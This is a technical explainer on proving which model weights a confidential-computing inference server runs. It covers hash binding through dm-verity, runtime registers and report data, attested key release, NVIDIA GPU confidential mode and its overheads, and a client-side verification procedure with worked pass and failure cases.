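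Tinfoil's blog post describes a simpler version that puts h itself on the command line. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes the version with the configuration file. dm-verity checks only the disk it protects, so an engine could load other weights from somewhere else. The configuration file closes this gap by also fixing the engine's start-up command, which points to the verified folder.

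A verifier can read h from the public configuration file, hash the file and compute the expected measurement. On TDX, RTMR[2] covers the command line. On SEV-SNP, the launch measurement covers it only if the host boots the kernel directly.

Tinfoil has published its own figures for the overhead of dm-verity. The hash tree takes 0.8% extra storage, and building the image took 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2, a 554 GB model. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with dm-verity when none of the data is already in memory. Tinfoil expects Linux 6.19 to improve these reads by about 35%. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model runs at full speed.

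The verifier also has to rule out dm-verity's weaker settings. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a bad block but still returns it, according to the Linux kernel documentation. With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel checks each block only on the first read. This brings back the rereading problem, because the host can return the right block once and a different one later. Measured software sets these options, so anyone who can inspect that software can check them.

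dm-verity also needs the image's size and salt, which a disk can store in a header. Since the operator controls the disk, Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) ignores the header. It takes the size from the measured configuration and derives the salt from the model's name and version.

With this binding, a user has to trust the chip maker, the firmware, the kernel and the start-up program. The user doesn't have to trust the engine to compute or report h correctly, but still has to trust it to use the weights it reads, because a malicious engine could download a different model over the network.

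### Logging the hash in a runtime register

Logging suits a server that chooses its model after starting. On TDX, it could work like this:

1. The VM starts measured software that isn't tied to any particular model.
2. A loading program reads the weights into protected memory and computes h.
3. Before the engine uses the weights, the program extends RTMR[3] with an entry for h and adds the same entry to the event log.
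4. The verifier checks the log against the register value in the signed quote and looks for h.

Since Linux 6.16, a program can extend a register by writing to a file, according to the Linux kernel documentation (2025). Each write has to be exactly 48 bytes long. The model hash is only 32 bytes, so the program could write the SHA-384 hash of a labelled entry:

```
x       = SHA-384("model hash: " || h)
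RTMR[3] = SHA-384(48 zero bytes || x)
```

If this is the register's only entry, the verifier can compute the expected value in advance.

The program should log the hash before it uses the weights. Otherwise, malicious code in the checkpoint folder could run first and log the hash of a harmless model. *tsm-mr* (2025), the proposal for this Linux interface, gives a similar example of recording a container's hash before running the container.

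The COCOON network uses RTMR[3] for its configuration. COCOON's *TDX and Guest Images* explains that the start-up program copies the configuration into the VM, hashes the copy and extends the register with the hash. Copying first avoids having to reread the original after hashing. The hash leaves out a folder of runtime variables because they change often and, according to COCOON, can't affect security or correctness.

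COCOON does not make clear whether this register identifies the model. It lists the model's dm-verity hash among the runtime variables, but also says that the configuration hash ensures the model's integrity. A verifier would have to check the source code to find out. COCOON's server program also sends clients the model's name and hash, so a client that trusts the measured program could rely on those instead.

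SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, so logging needs a virtual TPM. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes one, but a user would have to trust Google to report h correctly. Running a virtual TPM inside the VM avoids this but is harder to set up.

Imamura suggests that the hash could also go into the log of Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture. This is risky for large files on the host's disk, because the kernel can hash a file when the engine opens it, discard part of it from memory and later reread that part from disk without checking it again. Putting the files under dm-verity would solve this.

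With logging, the user has to trust the measured software to hash the weights it loads and to record every load.

### Writing the hash into report data

The 64-byte report data field works the same way on TDX and SEV-SNP and needs no virtual TPM. The measured server program hashes the weights as it loads them and keeps the hash, h, in memory. When a client asks for evidence, the program puts h in the field and the processor signs the report. The client checks the software's measurement before comparing the hash, because the processor signs whatever value the software supplies.

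Two other values usually compete for the same 64 bytes. One is a fresh random number from the client, which shows that the report is new. The other is the hash of the server's public key, which connects the report to the encrypted connection. The program can combine all three:

```
report data = SHA-512(h || hash of public key || random number)
```

It then sends the three values with the report so that the client can recompute the result.

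Duddu and He hash the weights once at start-up and reuse the hash for every later answer. Their program also creates a software signing key inside the TEE, gets one hardware report that covers the key, and signs later statements with it, so it needs no new hardware report each time. When their system answered questions about a private document, measuring and signing added 0.07–0.13% to the running time with hardware reports and 0.003–0.005% with the software key.

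With this binding, the user has to trust that the server program hashes the right weights and that nobody takes control of the VM afterwards.

### Mismatches and updates

| | Enforce | Log | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for h on TDX | Configuration file covered by RTMR[2] | RTMR[3] and its event log | Report data |
| Evidence for h on SEV-SNP | Configuration file covered by the launch measurement, with a direct boot | A virtual TPM's register and its event log | Report data |
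| Wrong weights on the disk | The engine gets a read error | The server runs, and the log contains another hash | The server runs, and the report contains another hash |
| New model | New configuration, new reference value and a restart | Load the weights and add an entry | Load the weights and issue a new report |
| Old model's hash after the change | Gone after the restart | Stays in the register until a restart | Gone from new reports |

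Enforcement is the only binding that protects users who don't check anything, and only against changes to the disk. An operator could still start the VM with a configuration file for a different model. The server would run normally, and only clients that checked the measurement would notice that it had changed.

Enforcement makes updating a model more work. According to Tinfoil's *Model weights*, the customer prepares the new weights, replaces two values in the configuration file and releases a new version. An automated workflow then computes the new expected measurements and publishes them in a transparency log. This is manageable for a lab that updates its model every few weeks, but it would be awkward for a server that switches between dozens of fine-tuned models during the day.

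With logging, the register contains both hashes after an update. The verifier can see which model the server loaded last, but can't be sure which one produced a given answer unless the software keeps only one model loaded or signs the hash with each answer.

A lab can also enforce the hash without changing the software measurement for each model. The host writes h into HOST_DATA on AMD or MRCONFIGID on Intel when it creates the VM, and the measured start-up program passes that value to dm-verity. The host could write another model's hash, but that hash would appear in every report.

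The Linux kernel can also require a valid signature on the root hash before it opens the disk, but this is less useful here. If the measured software accepted any hash signed by the lab, the lab could change models without changing the measurement. As with AMD's identity block, the lab's signature isn't enough for a user who doubts the lab.

For the running example, enforcement is the best choice because the server runs one model for long periods and most users will never inspect a report. A server that loads models on demand could combine the methods by opening each model under dm-verity and logging its root hash. It could then start loading without first hashing all 140 GB.

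### Delivering the weights without showing them to the operator

Hashing doesn't keep the weights secret, so the lab has to encrypt them before uploading them, and the server needs the key to decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI lab, points out that the server software can't contain any of the lab's secrets. The software image is normally unencrypted, so the operator could extract any secrets in it.

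The paper's solution is a key service that releases the key only after checking an attestation report. For the lab's model, it would work as follows:

1. The lab encrypts the disk image and stores it with the cloud operator. The key service holds the decryption key.
2. The confidential VM starts and creates a temporary key pair in protected memory.
3. The VM connects to the key service and sends an attestation report that covers its temporary public key.
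4. The key service checks the chip maker's signature and compares the measurements with the lab's list of approved software.
5. If the report passes, the service encrypts the decryption key with the VM's public key and sends it back.
6. The VM decrypts the weights as it reads them.

The operator carries all these messages but can't read the decryption key, because the temporary private key never leaves the VM.

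With enforcement, the report in step 3 already covers h, so the key service can release the key only for that model. With the other two bindings, the VM can't compute h until it has decrypted the weights. The key service therefore receives a report that covers only the software, and users need a later report that includes h.

The model hash should cover the decrypted image. The evaluator can then compute the hash from the files it tested, and the lab can encrypt the same model with a new key without invalidating the evaluation record. Tinfoil's encrypted format does this by decrypting each block before dm-verity checks it. The format also encrypts the hash tree. Otherwise, the operator could compare the block hashes with those of public models to look for shared pieces.

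Encrypted weights still need the hash check. Tinfoil's format uses AES-XTS, a disk cipher that hides data but doesn't detect changes to it. Tinfoil's writable encrypted volumes do detect changes, but Tinfoil warns that the host can still restore an older copy. Checking the weights against h would catch both altered and older models.

#### Who controls the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The cloud operator's own service is the most convenient and may already support attestation checks. But anyone who took over the lab's administrator account could edit the service's rules, and the operator could bypass them, which makes this option unsuitable for a lab that doesn't trust its cloud operator.

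The lab can instead run the service on its own machines. It then has to protect the keys and write code that checks attestation reports correctly, which is difficult. A mistake could release the weights to a fake server.

The service can also run inside a TEE, so the key never leaves protected memory. According to the paper, a RAND report on protecting model weights effectively requires this for its two highest security levels. However, some TEEs have no secure permanent storage, so the service may lose its keys if it restarts.

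Wherever the service runs, the lab has to keep the list of approved software short. If the lab finds a security flaw in an old version but leaves that version on the list, the operator can run the old version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. The service should also refuse any VM running in debug mode, because the operator may be able to read its memory. For especially sensitive models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load weights.

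Labs can use existing tools for some of this. *SNPGuard* (2024) describes an open-source tool for SEV-SNP that handles the whole process, from preparing the VM to checking its report and sending it secrets.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference architecture for running private models, divides the work among several parties. The model provider decides which measurements are acceptable. A separate key-release authority maintains the reference values, applies the policy and records each release. The platform operator runs the machines and can switch a server off or block its network connection, but it never gets the keys.

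NVIDIA states that this arrangement doesn't protect against a malicious VM image from the model provider or a compromised key-release administrator. The VM image risk matters to users who doubt the lab. Key release protects the lab's weights from the operator, but it doesn't show users which model the lab chose. The lab could release the key for an untested model to the same approved software, so users still need to check h.

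### What a published hash reveals

Nobody can recover the weights from h, but people can compare h with other hashes. If two services publish the same h, they run the same model. A match could show that a company selling "its own" model is reselling someone else's.

A new hash also shows that the model has changed, and a transparency log shows roughly when the lab published the hash. Competitors could use this to follow the lab's release schedule, but they couldn't tell from the hashes how much the model had changed.

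Anyone can also compare h with the hashes of public models, and reproducible packaging like Tinfoil's makes this easy. A match would show that a supposedly private model is an unmodified public one. Fine-tuning would prevent a match, but a standard conversion might not, because an outsider could run the same conversion and hash the result. If someone stole the lab's weights and posted them online, anyone could use h to confirm that they were genuine.

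A manifest can reveal more than a single hash because it lists a hash for each file. A lab that fine-tunes a public model often keeps the original tokenizer, and the tokenizer's hash would then identify the model family. The lab can avoid this by publishing the hash of the manifest and keeping the manifest private.

File sizes can also reveal information. Tinfoil's example configuration for Gemma 4 31B lists the size of the image's data as 62,578,683,904 bytes, or about 31.3 billion parameters at two bytes each. Someone who saw that the lab's secret model was 140 GB could do the same calculation, though they would have to guess the precision. The lab could pad its images to a standard size, such as 200 GB, and pay for the extra storage, but the operator would still see how much data the server reads and how many GPUs it uses.

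### When to add a salt

A company can stop people from comparing hashes by publishing a salted commitment. It picks a random 32-byte salt, r, keeps it secret and publishes c:

```
c = SHA-256(r || h)
```

Someone who suspects that the service runs a particular public model can compute h for that model but can't compute c without r. The company can't later claim that c stands for a different model, because it would have to find another input with the same hash.

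Salting the hash helps when outsiders might already have the weights, for example when a company serves a public model and wants to keep its choice secret. It does little for a lab that trained its own model, since nobody else has the files to compare. It would still prevent people from using the published hash to confirm that leaked weights were genuine.

The simplest way to use the commitment is to put c in the evaluation record instead of h. The evaluator computes c from the tested files and r, and the key service sends r to the server with the decryption key. The measured server program computes c from r and the weights it loads, and puts it in the report data. A user then compares the c in the record with the c in the attestation report, which is no harder than comparing two copies of h. The record would also have to omit or salt its manifest hash, or people could test their guesses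 against it.

With enforcement, the configuration file usually makes h public. The company could instead use a secret random salt in the dm-verity tree, so that the root acts as the commitment. The salt in Tinfoil's format doesn't hide anything from someone who knows the model's name and version, because the tool derives the salt from those two values.

Salting makes some checks harder. If c changes, a user can't tell whether the company changed the model or only the salt. Researchers also can't tell whether two evaluation records with different salts describe the same model. And if the company uses a different salt for each service, the evaluator has to sign a separate record for each one, or the company has to give each verifier r and h privately. If any verifier leaked r, everyone could test their guesses again.

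## Extending the proof to the GPU

The binding between h and the attestation report covers the weights only while they are in the confidential VM's memory, no matter how the lab creates it. To answer prompts, the server copies the weights to a GPU, a separate device with its own memory and firmware. The cloud operator owns the GPU and controls the PCIe link between it and the CPU. With an ordinary GPU, the operator could read the weights on that link or overwrite them in the GPU's memory, and the attestation report would not change.

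NVIDIA addressed this with a confidential computing mode. It introduced the mode in its Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (the B200 and B300). NVIDIA describes its newer Rubin chips as the third generation to support it. The mode relies on a confidential VM because software in the VM sets up and controls the GPU.

NVIDIA publishes few details of how the mode works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the H100's design by tracing NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from its closed software and comparing what they found with the company's patents.

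### From a key in the chip to an encrypted link

NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into each GPU during manufacturing and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The rest happens when the GPU starts:

1. Code fixed in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware, and each piece checks the next. The driver in the VM supplies some of this firmware through memory that the operator can alter, so the GPU can't skip the checks.
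2. The GPU derives an attestation key from a secret in the chip and hashes of its firmware. The device identity key signs a certificate for this new key.
3. The GPU blocks outside access to most of its control registers and to a protected region that takes up most of its memory.
4. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret using an industry protocol called SPDM. They derive separate keys from it for each channel and direction, 44 in all on an H100.

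The GPU still can't read the VM's private memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that both can reach. The sender encrypts the data before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts it. The encryption adds a tag that no longer matches if anyone changes the data. Both sides also count messages, so the operator can't replay an old one.

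The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's main memory because the GPU has to calculate with them, so the firewall from step 3 protects them instead. The memory chips of an H100 are in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA doesn't claim to stop an attacker who opens the package and probes it. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with external memory chips, encrypts the data it sends to them, according to NVIDIA (2025).

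Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire register space from the host, in about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 1,042 of these reads still returned a value other than zero or an error code. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them matter.

They also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but only some of the information about them. The host can see when commands run and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop some. They could not establish how NVIDIA's closed CUDA software protects the weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide some evidence in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that large copies are protected. When a B200 sent 8.25 GiB to the VM, they counted 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption library. That test covered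 data leaving the GPU, whereas weights are copied to it.

### How the model hash reaches the GPU

The GPU's attestation report covers its firmware and settings, not the weights. It contains 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and firmware versions. Intel (2026) publishes an example of the verified results, which list those versions and show whether debugging is off and whether the GPU started with signed firmware. No field identifies the model, so an 8-bit copy would go unnoticed, as it does in the launch measurement.

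The model hash reaches the GPU only through a chain that starts in the CPU:

1. The CPU's attestation report identifies the software in the confidential VM, including the GPU driver and the inference engine.
2. That software verifies the GPU before using it.
3. It checks the weights against h as it reads them from the disk.
4. The driver encrypts the checked weights and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its protected memory.

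A user who accepts this chain trusts the measured software to copy the weights it checked to the GPU. The GPU never hashes them. Someone who took over the VM could replace the weights in GPU memory without changing the launch measurement or the GPU's measurements.

The second step is easy to leave out. In full confidential mode, the driver blocks all work until software in the VM sets a "ready" flag. NVIDIA's attestation tool can set the flag after a successful check, but a user of the VM can also set it by hand. The lab's start-up program therefore has to verify the GPU before setting the flag, and anyone inspecting the published code should look for that check.

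### Verifying a GPU's report

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, and Gu and colleagues describe much the same procedure:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a random nonce.
2. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements in a report and signs it with its attestation key.
3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain.
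4. The verifier checks the report's signature and nonce.
5. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference manifests for them. These are signed lists of the expected measurements.
6. It compares each measurement with the lists. A single mismatch means the GPU fails.

The verifier can be NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or a program inside the VM. The remote service returns a signed token with an overall pass or fail and detailed results for each GPU. A local verifier doesn't depend on the remote service's result, but it still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data.

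In the IETF's terms, NVIDIA is the endorser, the reference value provider and, if the lab uses the remote service, also the verifier. Much of the GPU's firmware is closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild it to check the reference values. Passing attestation shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA approved, but users have to trust NVIDIA about what that firmware does.

A GPU that hasn't been tampered with sometimes fails attestation. Google Cloud warns that the ninth measurement may not match, and that the customer then has to stop the VM and start it again, because rebooting from inside the VM doesn't help. The lab's software should still refuse to load the weights in such cases. If it ignored this known fault, it could also miss an attack that produces the same mismatch.

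### Tying the two reports to one server

Suppose the operator gives the lab's VM an ordinary GPU and keeps a genuine confidential H100 in another server. A TDX quote from the first server and a GPU report from the second would both have valid signatures. Using the same nonce in both would show that they are recent, but not that the VM is using that H100.

Intel's Trust Authority, an online verification service, offers combined attestation for TDX servers. The client sends a TDX quote together with evidence from up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the quote, normally forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and returns one token containing both results. However, Intel describes the two sets of evidence as independent and allows the GPU to be on a remote server, so the token alone doesn't prove that the GPU is attached to the VM.

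The measured software has to provide that connection. Chantasantitam and colleagues do this in PAL\*M by including the GPU's signed statement in the measurements that go into the TDX report data. The lab's server could extend the earlier formula in the same way:

```
report data = SHA-512(h || hash of public key || random number
                        || hash of GPU evidence)
```

The user checks the CPU's signature and the software measurement, then recomputes this value. If the published software accepts evidence only from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted session, the user can conclude that this GPU received the weights. The same method works on SEV-SNP.

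If the operator swapped the GPU, the replacement wouldn't have the session keys, so the driver would have to set up a new session. The software should then verify the new GPU before sending it anything. This assumes that nobody can forge the GPU's report.

### Serving a model on several GPUs

The lab's 140 GB of weights don't fit on one H100. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, which leaves almost no room for the data the engine keeps about each conversation. Early releases of the confidential mode allowed only one GPU per VM, so they couldn't practically serve this model at 16 bits. Gu and colleagues could give their test VM only one of the eight H100s in their server.

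NVIDIA then added Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs. One confidential VM receives all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. The driver encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but NVIDIA removed encryption from NVLink, the fast link between GPUs, to improve performance. It also extended attestation to the switches.

GPUs that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results. An attacker who could tamper with the NVLink connections could change the model's answers without affecting any measurement. Tampering would normally require physical access to the server, which the cloud operator has. Multi-GPU work on Hopper requires Protected PCIe, so Pour Demain's trial on eight H200s would have had the same weakness.

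Blackwell can also encrypt NVLink traffic. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software still supported only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM, according to its release notes. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists support for up to eight B200s or B300s.

For the running example, a single B200 may be the simplest choice. It has 183 GB of usable memory, so about 43 GB would remain after loading the weights, and there would be no NVLink traffic to protect. The lab might still have to rent a whole server, because in NVIDIA's reference design for confidential containers, all GPUs on a host must be assigned to the same VM (*Supported Platforms*).

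When a model is spread over several servers, each server's confidential VM has to check its share of the weights and verify its own GPUs. The VMs also have to verify one another and encrypt the traffic between them, or the operator could slip in a server running something else. A user needs evidence for every server, or for one server whose measured software checks the others.

Confidential mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without going through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid explain that the data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. They didn't measure the resulting slowdown.

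Rubin could avoid this for models that fit in one rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. A verifier would then need evidence covering 108 processors and the switches between them.

### Giving the GPU direct access to protected memory

Bounce buffers add work for the CPU and rely on the driver to select which data to encrypt, so a mistake in the driver can expose data. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO are designed to remove these buffers. Trusted components on the CPU side verify the GPU's identity and firmware and pass the evidence to the VM, which accepts or rejects the device. Once accepted, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link.

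This would also strengthen the connection between the two reports, because the CPU platform would help verify the attached GPU. The GPU's report would still not include the model hash, so measured software would still have to check the weights.

The technology isn't ready for the lab's server. It needs support from the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them. NVIDIA plans to support it on Blackwell but not on Hopper, and Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used only bounce buffers on both. Linux 6.19 added initial support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid wrote in their 2026 benchmark that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping on their system.

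### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They ran the same models on a server with eight B200s, with TDX and the GPU's confidential mode both on or both off. Most of their runs used SGLang, an open-source inference engine:

| GPUs and software | Model | Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 | 34–39% |
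| One, standard SGLang, overlap off | Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion parameters | 16 to 64 | 1.7–2.8% |
| One, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B, quantised | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| Four, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 32 | 1.5% |
| Eight, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Eight, patched SGLang, answers of 256 tokens | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 14.4% |

In confidential mode, the GPU calculates at almost full speed, and the slowdown comes from communication. Sending the GPU one instruction takes 15.7 microseconds, up from 3.5. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per token step, confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. Recording the whole step as a CUDA Graph, a technique that interpretability tools have to turn off, cut the increase to 4%. Asad and Grunseid put the added time at about 12 microseconds per instruction, but this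 accounts for only 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added in this test, so their figure is better treated as a minimum.

The 34–39% loss has another cause. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, so the copying adds little delay. Confidential mode makes the scheduler wait for the copy, so the GPU sits idle. The patch moves the copying to a separate thread. Nemotron's design already prevents this overlap, so its loss was small.

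With several GPUs, NVLink encryption reduces the bandwidth between them by 10–18%, an overhead that software can't remove. The effect is greatest while the GPUs process the prompt, so it matters most when answers are short. With eight GPUs, the performance loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Most of these results come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points, but the 1.5% and 2.8–3.6% figures come from repeated runs.

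NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300s and measured performance losses of 1.0–7.5%. It advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen settings it tested reached 98%. Schambach and colleagues measured losses for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 of 62.8% with one request at a time and 35% with 64. They used different serving software and a small model, which gives the GPU little work per instruction.

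The Qwen2.5-72B result is the closest to the running example. The lab's 16-bit weights would give the GPU more work per token, so the fixed overhead should take up an even smaller share of the time. A lab that installs standard software without tuning it could still lose a third of its capacity. The patches also change the inference engine, so the lab would have to publish a new reference value after installing them.

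Loading the model also takes longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 GB per second with the mode on and 51.6 GB per second with it off. Copying the lab's 140 GB would therefore take 40 seconds instead of about three. In another of their tests, the encrypted link reached 10 GB per second, which would cut the copying time to 14 seconds. Hashing the weights on one core could take several minutes, so the link to the GPU is unlikely to be the main delay even at the slower speed.

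## Checking the evidence before sending a prompt

The lab's server can now produce evidence about its software, weights and GPU. This evidence protects a user only if the client, a program on the user's side, examines it before sending the first prompt. The client also has to link the evidence to evaluation record EV-2026-118, and it should send no prompts if any part is missing.

### The client's procedure

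Suppose the server runs on Intel TDX with one B200 GPU and enforces the model hash through its measured configuration file. The file already fixes the model hash, so the report data needs to cover only three values:

```
report data = SHA-512(hash of public key || random number
                        || hash of GPU evidence)
```

The client then works through nine steps:

1. Send a fresh random number. The client opens an encrypted connection and sends a 32-byte nonce. The server returns a signed quote, the event log, the configuration file, the GPU's evidence and the certificates.
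2. Check the signature and the nonce. The client follows the certificates from the quote to its own copy of Intel's root certificate and checks that Intel has revoked none of them. It then recomputes the report data, using the nonce it sent.
3. Check the patch level and debug mode. The client rejects processor firmware with known flaws and any VM in debug mode.
4. Match the software. The client replays the event log and compares the firmware, kernel and start-up program with the measurements of a published build.
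5. Extract the model hash. The client hashes the configuration file and compares the result with the hash on the kernel's command line. It then reads the model hash and the configuration hash from the file.
6. Verify the GPU. The client checks the GPU's evidence against NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, and confirms that confidential mode is on.
7. Check the evaluation record. The client fetches the record from the transparency log and checks the evaluator's signature, the log's receipt and the expiry date. It looks for any sign that the evaluator has withdrawn the record, then compares both hashes with the server's.
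8. Check the connection. The client hashes the public key that the server used to set up the connection and compares it with the key hash in the report data.
9. Send the prompt.

On AMD SEV-SNP, the certificates in step 2 lead to AMD's root key. If the host boots the kernel directly, the client uses the launch measurement instead of the event log in steps 4 and 5.

Prem, a company that sells confidential inference, builds a similar procedure into its client library. Prem warns that a valid signature from the manufacturer shows only that the evidence came from genuine hardware, not that the software is an approved release. The library sends no prompt if a check fails. It also reports a rejected account key separately from failed evidence, so that users don't mistake a billing problem for an attack. A developer can turn the checks off with one setting.

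Some services shorten step 6. COCOON, for example, checks the GPU while the VM starts but doesn't include the result in the certificate that clients receive. The client has to trust that the measured software would not have started if the GPU had failed the check. This is reasonable if someone has inspected that software, but the client can't repeat the GPU check.

The client also needs, in advance, a list of the software builds it accepts and a list of the evaluators it trusts. If the lab could add its own key to the list of evaluators, it could sign a favorable record for any model. The client must choose the builds carefully too. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests confidential services every day, found in May 2026 that Phala's models on a service called RedPill started from a development image that let the operator log in remotely. The hardware measured the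 image correctly, so a client with that build on its list would have accepted it.

### One pass and three failures

Suppose the user connects on 5 December 2026 and everything is in order. With shortened, invented hashes, the client's checks look like this:

| Step | What the client receives | What it compares this with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Report data `e35c...91af` | The hash of key hash `c96a...0f38`, its own nonce `7e21...b9d4` and GPU evidence hash `16bd...a472` | Match |
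| 3 | Firmware version; debug off | Intel's current security information | Up to date |
| 4 | MRTD `3fa8...61c2` and the event log | The published build | Match |
| 5 | Configuration file with hash `58d0...e713` | The hash on the kernel's command line | Match |
| 6 | GPU evidence | NVIDIA's certificates and reference values | Pass |
| 7 | Model hash `4be1...c07a`, configuration hash `a7f0...22b9` | Record EV-2026-118, valid until 9 May 2027 | Match |
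| 8 | Connection key with hash `c96a...0f38` | The key hash in the report data | Match |

The client sends the prompt.

Suppose the lab switches to an 8-bit copy of the model to save money and writes a new configuration file for it. Steps 2 to 6 still pass, because the hardware and software are genuine. But the new file contains the model hash `d2f7...8e16`, so the comparison in step 7 fails.

If the engine instead rounded the original weights while loading them, only the configuration hash would differ from the record, so the client would detect the change in step 7 only if it compared both hashes.

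A replayed report fails earlier, at step 2. Suppose an attacker broke into one of the lab's servers for a few minutes in November, copied its private key and latest report, and now impersonates the server from another machine. The old report has a valid signature and lists the right software and model. Even step 8 would pass, because the attacker holds the private key that matches the report. But the old report doesn't include the nonce `7e21...b9d4`, so the client gets a different value when it recomputes the report data.

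A withdrawn record is the easiest failure to miss, because nothing on the server has changed. On 14 January 2027 the evaluator withdraws EV-2026-118 after discovering a new jailbreak. A user connects on 20 January. The server passes steps 2 to 6, the hashes match, and the record's signature, receipt and expiry date are still valid. The client also requires a signed note, no more than seven days old, confirming that the record has not been withdrawn. The latest note dates from 11 January, so step 7 fails. A user who connected on 16 January would not have been stopped unless the client had also searched the log for newer statements about the model.

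### Why a nonce and a key check are both needed

The nonce shows that the report is new, but it doesn't show which machine is at the other end of the connection. A machine between the user and the server could forward the nonce to the genuine server and pass the new report back, while using its own key for the user's connection. Step 2 would pass, but step 8 would fail because the report data contains the genuine server's key.

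An attacker could still pass both checks by stealing a private key that the genuine server continues to use. The attacker would forward the nonce to that server, get a fresh report that covers the stolen key, and use the key to decrypt the user's prompt. Servers can reduce this risk by replacing their keys often.

A better protection is to include the handshake transcript, meaning all the messages that established the connection, in what the server's report covers. The genuine server never took part in the attacker's handshake with the user, so its report would cover a different transcript. The security company Trail of Bits recommends this protection in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found that a library Google uses for attested connections didn't cover the full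 transcript, though they rated the overall risk as low.

### Checking the report or relying on a service

A client can verify the processor's report itself or accept the result of an online attestation service. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses both methods for its encrypted Model Vault, which runs models on servers reserved for one customer. According to Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API*, requests must go through a proxy on the customer's side, which connects only if the evidence passes its check.

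Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how the check depends on the server's processor:

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the processor's evidence | The customer's proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
| What the proxy receives | The raw evidence | A token signed by Intel |
| What keeps it fresh | A new nonce from the proxy each time it fetches the server's key | A nonce from Intel, and a token that expires within minutes |
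| Where the expected measurements come from | A signed policy that the proxy downloads | A policy registered with Intel, whose name and hash are in the token |

The IETF calls the AMD arrangement a background check and the Intel one a passport. The AMD arrangement still depends partly on an outside service, because the proxy sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and checks the signature on NVIDIA's result.

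The proxy needs less verification code on the Intel path, and the customer already trusts Intel as the chip maker. But the customer also depends on Intel to run its service correctly. Intel offers some protection against a rogue operator by proving that the service runs unmodified code inside TEEs. With the token, an attacker also has a few minutes to reuse a stolen key with an old result.

A client that relies on a service must still check the signature on the token, or anyone could write a token with a passing result. In May 2026, the registry found that Phala's verifier was reading tokens from Intel and NVIDIA without checking their signatures. The client should also compare the policy's hash with that of a published policy. Otherwise, a lab could register a lenient policy and truthfully report that its server had passed.

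In the running example, the user doubts the lab and wants as few outside dependencies as possible, so checking the evidence on the user's side is better. A service could still save work. Intel's token can include the runtime registers, which the client could use to confirm the configuration file and read the model hash. The client would then have to check the evaluation record itself.

The user also has to trust the program that does the checking. Cohere supplies the proxy that checks its own servers, and Meta writes the WhatsApp app that checks Meta's servers. A user who doubts the lab should use a client that someone else has written or inspected.

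### Many servers behind one address

A busy service runs many copies of the model. A load balancer sends each request to whichever server is free, so a user might check one server and have the prompt go to another.

The client can prevent this by encrypting the prompt so that only the checked server has the key to decrypt it. If the load balancer sends the prompt elsewhere, the other server can't read it. The client then has to check each new server before using it. Prem reduces the repeated work by keeping the result of a successful check for 30 seconds and attaching the check's session number to the request. Prem cautions that this doesn't prove every detail of how its system distributes requests.

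Alternatively, the servers can share a key. The measured software would give the key to another server only after checking that server's evidence, including its model hash. If it checked only that server's software, a server with the 8-bit copy could get the key and answer prompts.

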